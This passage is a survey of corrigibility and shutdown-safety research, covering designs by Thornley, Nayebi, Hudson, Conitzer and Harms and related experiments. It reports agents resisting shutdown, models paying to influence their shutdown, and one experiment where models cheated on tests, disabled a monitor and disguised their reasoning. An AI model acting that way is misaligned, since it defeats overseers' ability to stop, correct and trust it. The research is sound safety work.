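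Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. For example, a hypothetical parcel program could give up one point to change the chance that its owner stops it at noon.

| What the program does | Points if it stops at noon | Points if it runs all day |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 4 | 10 |
| Spends a point to influence the press | 3 | 9 |

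The program leaves the button alone however likely a press is, because doing so is better for either length. It still has an incentive to work well, because better work raises its score for both lengths.

Thornley considered POST easier to instil than good values, or even than a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown, because POST doesn't depend on what people want. Whether an act counts as resisting does depend on this, since an agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user isn't. He presented POST as a third line of defence in case both good values and the aversion to resisting fail.

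Agents with incomplete preferences can end up paying for something they could have had for free, so one worry is that they might complete their preferences to protect themselves. Thornley answered that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but an engineer only needs an agent that is able to do it.

The proposal covers Requirements 2 and 3 when the agent would have to give something up to influence the button. Requirement 1 is built into the model, in which a press shuts the agent down at once. Requirement 4 remains a problem. In an online discussion of the proposal, one participant argued that the easiest way for an agent to make a helper is to copy itself, and a copy has the same preferences as the original. This argument covers copies but not the control software for heavy machinery in the 2015 paper, which an agent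 would write from scratch.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley's training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths, and the best it can do is choose at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues tested this on simple agents that move around a grid. The agents learned to vary the lengths of their lives and to pursue their goals effectively within each length.

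Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger neural networks and language models. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. They defined usefulness as the share of the available reward an agent collects, given the length it chose. Their grid agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally rewarded agents, depending on the learning algorithm.

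The most relevant test put two language models in a new kind of situation, where they could give something up to influence when they would be shut down. The group reported the results in a forum summary also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

| | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.23 |
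| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59, 0.01 | 0.53, 0.00 |

The results in the second row look much better than those in the first. After training, the models almost never preferred paying to every other option, but they still paid about a quarter of the time on average, and neutral agents shouldn't pay at all. The training clearly carried over to the new situation, but the models were small, and that rate of paying would be far too high for a system that could do damage.

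### Thorstad's two objections

Thorstad first questioned the theorem that motivates the proposal. He argued that a request to stop changes what the agent expects, and he challenged Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't mind tampering with its button in itself. Once asked to stop, an agent that cares about people's wishes may dislike tampering because it would be defying them, even if its life went the same way afterwards. Such an agent no longer meets Thornley's condition, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will resist.

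Thornley argued that an aversion to tampering would be hard to train into an agent. Thorstad replied that designers would need to train this aversion separately only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically asked it not to. He gave the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

The objection shows that the theorem's conditions are less innocuous than they look. It counts less against the proposal itself, because Thornley meant POST for agents whose concern for people turned out to be faulty or missing.

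Thorstad's other objection is that POST makes agents perform worse. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more. A conventionally trained agent presses it and collects both coins on the grid, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. If the short game allows one coin (an invented figure), the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long game allowed 100 coins, it would average 50.5 instead of 100. Both agents score perfectly on the group's measure of usefulness, which counts only how well an agent does given the length of its game. Thorstad acknowledged that Cullen and colleagues knew their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness.

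He compared the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay taxes because they reason that they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. This person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely.

The loss occurs exactly when the agent could gain by running longer, and that gain is also its reason to resist shutdown. A neutral agent must give up some of the gain. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how strongly capable agents would resist shutdown without the training, which Thorstad thinks people have overestimated.

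### Separate goals in a fixed order

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed the practice of combining all of an agent's goals into one reward. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proved that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five requirements across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off and earn nothing from then on, or replace its reward with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could earn without tampering. The reward function also gives positive scores to some states that people consider catastrophic.

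Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point per step honestly, and points at each step count for 90% as much as points at the step before. Working honestly forever is then worth at most 10 points. If the agent rewires itself to receive 2.1 points per step, the steps after the rewiring are worth 18.9 points. Switching off is worth nothing. The agent therefore prefers rewiring itself to working honestly, and working honestly to switching off.

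Nayebi's theorem covers only agents that care about future rewards and get zero reward after shutdown. Indifference designs instead compensate the agent when the shutdown button is pressed.

Nayebi's solution has five separate goals, which always take priority in the same order.

| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching off without asking |
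| Access to the switch | 0 if the off switch works as well as before, otherwise negative |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 if any is false |
| Low impact | 0 if the agent leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, otherwise negative |
| The task | Ordinary reward, within a fixed limit |

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, and the weights are far enough apart to enforce the order. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points and the weights are 73, 50, 42, 41 and 1. The agent loses 2 × 73 = 146 points by acting without approval instead of waiting, and it can gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 points on truthfulness, impact and the task. The order would no longer hold if the task reward had no upper limit.

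Nayebi proved that the agent meets Requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5 in a one-round game. It does so by always waiting for approval, the outcome Carey had worried about, and it benefits people only if they reject harmful proposals. Nayebi proved separately that a corrigible agent can have harmful effects on average, and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible.

Requirement 4 applies when there are more rounds, in which the agent can start new agents. The design meets it by giving every new agent the same five goals. Nobody can check this in general if an attacker may have altered an agent. Nayebi proved that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A fixed number of steps can still be checked feasibly.

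The guarantee is much weaker for longer games than for a single round. Let γ be the weight of a reward one round later, relative to 1 for a reward now. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights and the largest weighted task reward. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and therefore smaller than a quarter of M, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The agent must therefore give little weight to the next round. Even at γ = 0.1, the bound on the probability of failure multiplies the agent's errors by a factor that reaches 111 after three rounds and more than a billion after ten. For long tasks, the theorem guarantees almost nothing unless the agent makes practically no errors.

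In a 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi called the work the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The design in that version also penalises the agent for changing its own goals or getting people to change them.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining these ideas in an agent that is unsure of its goal, leaves some options unranked against each other and ranks some goals strictly above others. It models shutdown as a game in which a person tells the agent to shut down and gives it evidence about the person's preferences. One of its conditions is that an agent told to shut down should always have a better option than blocking the shutdown.

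### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. The method first lets the agent choose, with each action, whether to accept or reject any shutdown order or change of goal that arrives through an approved channel. Rejecting carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to give up anything to prevent an order in some other way.

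The next step removes the agent's reason to reject orders. The designers estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent rejected every order. They immediately give the agent that amount as a reward, whether or not it rejects them. They also add a small bonus for accepting, and the agent ignores later rewards.

Hudson's example is an agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown order. It can go straight to its target, or first make a detour to a button that disables the orders. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, an order arrives half the time and the bonus is 0.1.

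| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, reject orders | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept orders | 5 | 10.1 |
| Take the detour, reject orders | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour, accept orders | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts any order it receives. It earns the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no order comes, so it can't gain by provoking one. This meets Requirements 1, 2 and 3. Hudson also proved that until the first order arrives, the agent performs as well as it would with its original goal, which meets Requirement 5.

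The transformation also seems to remove the incentive to manage the news. In the 2015 coin example, an agent gained by building an arm that pressed the button on tails. In Hudson's calculation, a press never interrupts the work, so the coin is worth 5 on average with or without the arm, and building the arm wastes effort. The agent also ignores the future, which removes its reason to protect its goal. Nayebi's impossibility theorem assumes an agent that gives future rewards some weight, so it doesn't apply here.

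For Requirement 4, Hudson let the agent reject orders on behalf of every agent descended from it, and added a large penalty for creating agents that aren't corrigible. The penalty requires a list of the actions that would create such agents, and Hudson left a full definition of that list to later work. The 2015 objection to penalties applies here, since the agent may find a way to create one that isn't on the list.

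Hudson also acknowledged that the design doesn't discourage an agent from blocking orders when it gives up nothing by doing so, so people would have to ensure that disrupting their channels requires at least a small sacrifice. An agent may also cut off a channel as a side effect of another action, much as Armstrong's indifferent AI might take its off switch apart for the materials.

The first experiments used small grids. In one, the agent had to disable a shutdown signal from an unapproved source but accept one from an approved source. Agents trained on the transformed goal usually succeeded, while those trained in other ways almost never did. In a second, a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, but it also made the agent seek out updates.

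Hudson then gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw that they meant to cheat. Some were also told that they could disable the monitor.

| | Told to pass the tests | Also told how to disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
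| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models given the transformed goal cheated as often as before but nearly stopped trying to avoid being caught. Hudson intended this, because the method doesn't change what the agent is trying to do. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it shows that the models could follow such a goal when it was explained to them, but not that training would give them a lasting goal of this kind.

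Hudson also criticised other designs, arguing that Thornley's agents fall short of corrigibility because they treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. An agent that ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time might plan to run long after the command even though it will almost certainly stop.

### Proposals that change the requirements

Requirement 3 forbids an agent to seek its own shutdown, but some researchers would drop it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early example from Martin and colleagues (2016). Their model includes a "death" state that an agent can't leave, and they showed one way to make an agent seek it. The 2024 paper calls such an agent "suicidal" because it will shut down immediately if it can.

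*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops Goldstein and Robinson's idea. The AI's first goal is to be shut down, and its second is to be useful if it can't achieve that. The designers put it inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with a simple shutdown button between them. They make the inner sandbox just weak enough that any AI with a dangerous ability could break out. An AI that can't escape does useful work instead. If the designers fear that the AI might get unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts it down on its first visit.

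Unlike the 2015 model, this arrangement doesn't rely on people to notice the danger or press the button. Conitzer thought they might miss the danger, or value the AI's benefits too much to stop it. But the designers have to foresee every dangerous ability and provide an exit for each. The AI may do damage while shutting itself down, or first start other systems to keep itself off. People might respond to an unexpected shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, which would defeat the purpose. They might also come to depend on an AI that later finds the button. Conitzer recommended the idea as a failsafe on top of other methods, and it looks more promising in that role than as a design by itself.

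Max Harms of MIRI would change Requirement 5 instead. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms proposed training an AI only to be corrigible. It would have no moral values or views about how the world should be, and would leave those questions to the people in charge. Its normal work would be whatever they asked for, so designers wouldn't have to balance a separate U_N against shutdown.

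An AI of this kind is only as good as the people it obeys. Harms called the plan "extremely dangerous" and would prefer to slow the development of more capable systems. At the time of the interview, the idea also hadn't led to any training runs or benchmarks. Hudson's design is also vulnerable to misuse by the people in control, though less so. Hudson acknowledged that whoever controls the approved channels can replace a beneficial goal with a selfish one.

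### How the designs compare

The table shows which requirements each design meets according to its author, subject to the conditions described above. *Human Control* provides a definition, not a design, so its row shows which requirements a system must meet to satisfy that definition.

| Design | 1: shuts down | 2: doesn't prevent | 3: doesn't cause | 4: subagents | 5: normal work | Main objection |
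|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but disputed | Yes | The agent has to identify a press correctly |
| *Human Control* | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Designers must estimate what is good for people |
| Thornley | Built into the model | If influence has a cost | If influence has a cost | No | Within each length of life | Gives up the gains from running longer |
| Nayebi | Yes | Yes | Yes | New agents inherit the goals | With approval | Asks before every action |
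| Hudson | Yes | If prevention has a cost | Yes | Needs a list of forbidden actions | Yes | Tested only on grids and in prompts |
| Conitzer | Yes | Yes | Dropped | Open | As a second goal | The AI may do damage to get itself stopped |
| Harms | Intended | Intended | Intended | Open | Replaced by obedience | No experiments, and it obeys bad operators too |

Later designs do worst on requirement 4, the one about subagents, as designs did in 2015. A designer can usually specify how one agent values a press of the shutdown button, but specifying this for its subagents requires anticipating everything the agent might build.

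### MIRI's account in 2025

In 2025, MIRI restated that it wanted AI systems that reliably want to help and cooperate with their programmers, even as they become smarter and before they are perfectly aligned. Both conditions make the problem harder, because programmers would have less need to correct an already aligned system and could correct a weak one by force.

One reader answered that corrigibility only requires that someone can change a system's present goals, and that developers could do this crudely and in small steps. Another replied that corrigibility is meant to carry over to new situations and greater abilities. A third thought MIRI had failed because it wanted something silly, since no large human institution depends on people whose motives others can reprogram at will. This is a fair objection to perfect corrigibility, but it doesn't show that a partial version would be useless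 or easy to build.

Harms gave a more specific diagnosis in the interview. Researchers had tried to give an agent a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and also make it corrigible. Harms said this combination is fragile because the useful goal creates drives that work against corrigibility. The combinations of U_N and U_S that failed in 2015 fit this description.

Hudson's transformation is the most direct challenge to Harms's view. It can be applied to almost any goal and, in theory, removes the drives that make the combination fragile, but so far Hudson has trained only small grid agents this way. The agent also needs a forecast of how well each action would serve the original goal, and in a capable system that forecast would have to come from something that understands long-term plans. Hudson considered the risk that the forecaster would steer the agent toward actions that are easier to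 predict, and suggested setting two forecasters against each other to remove the incentive to do so.
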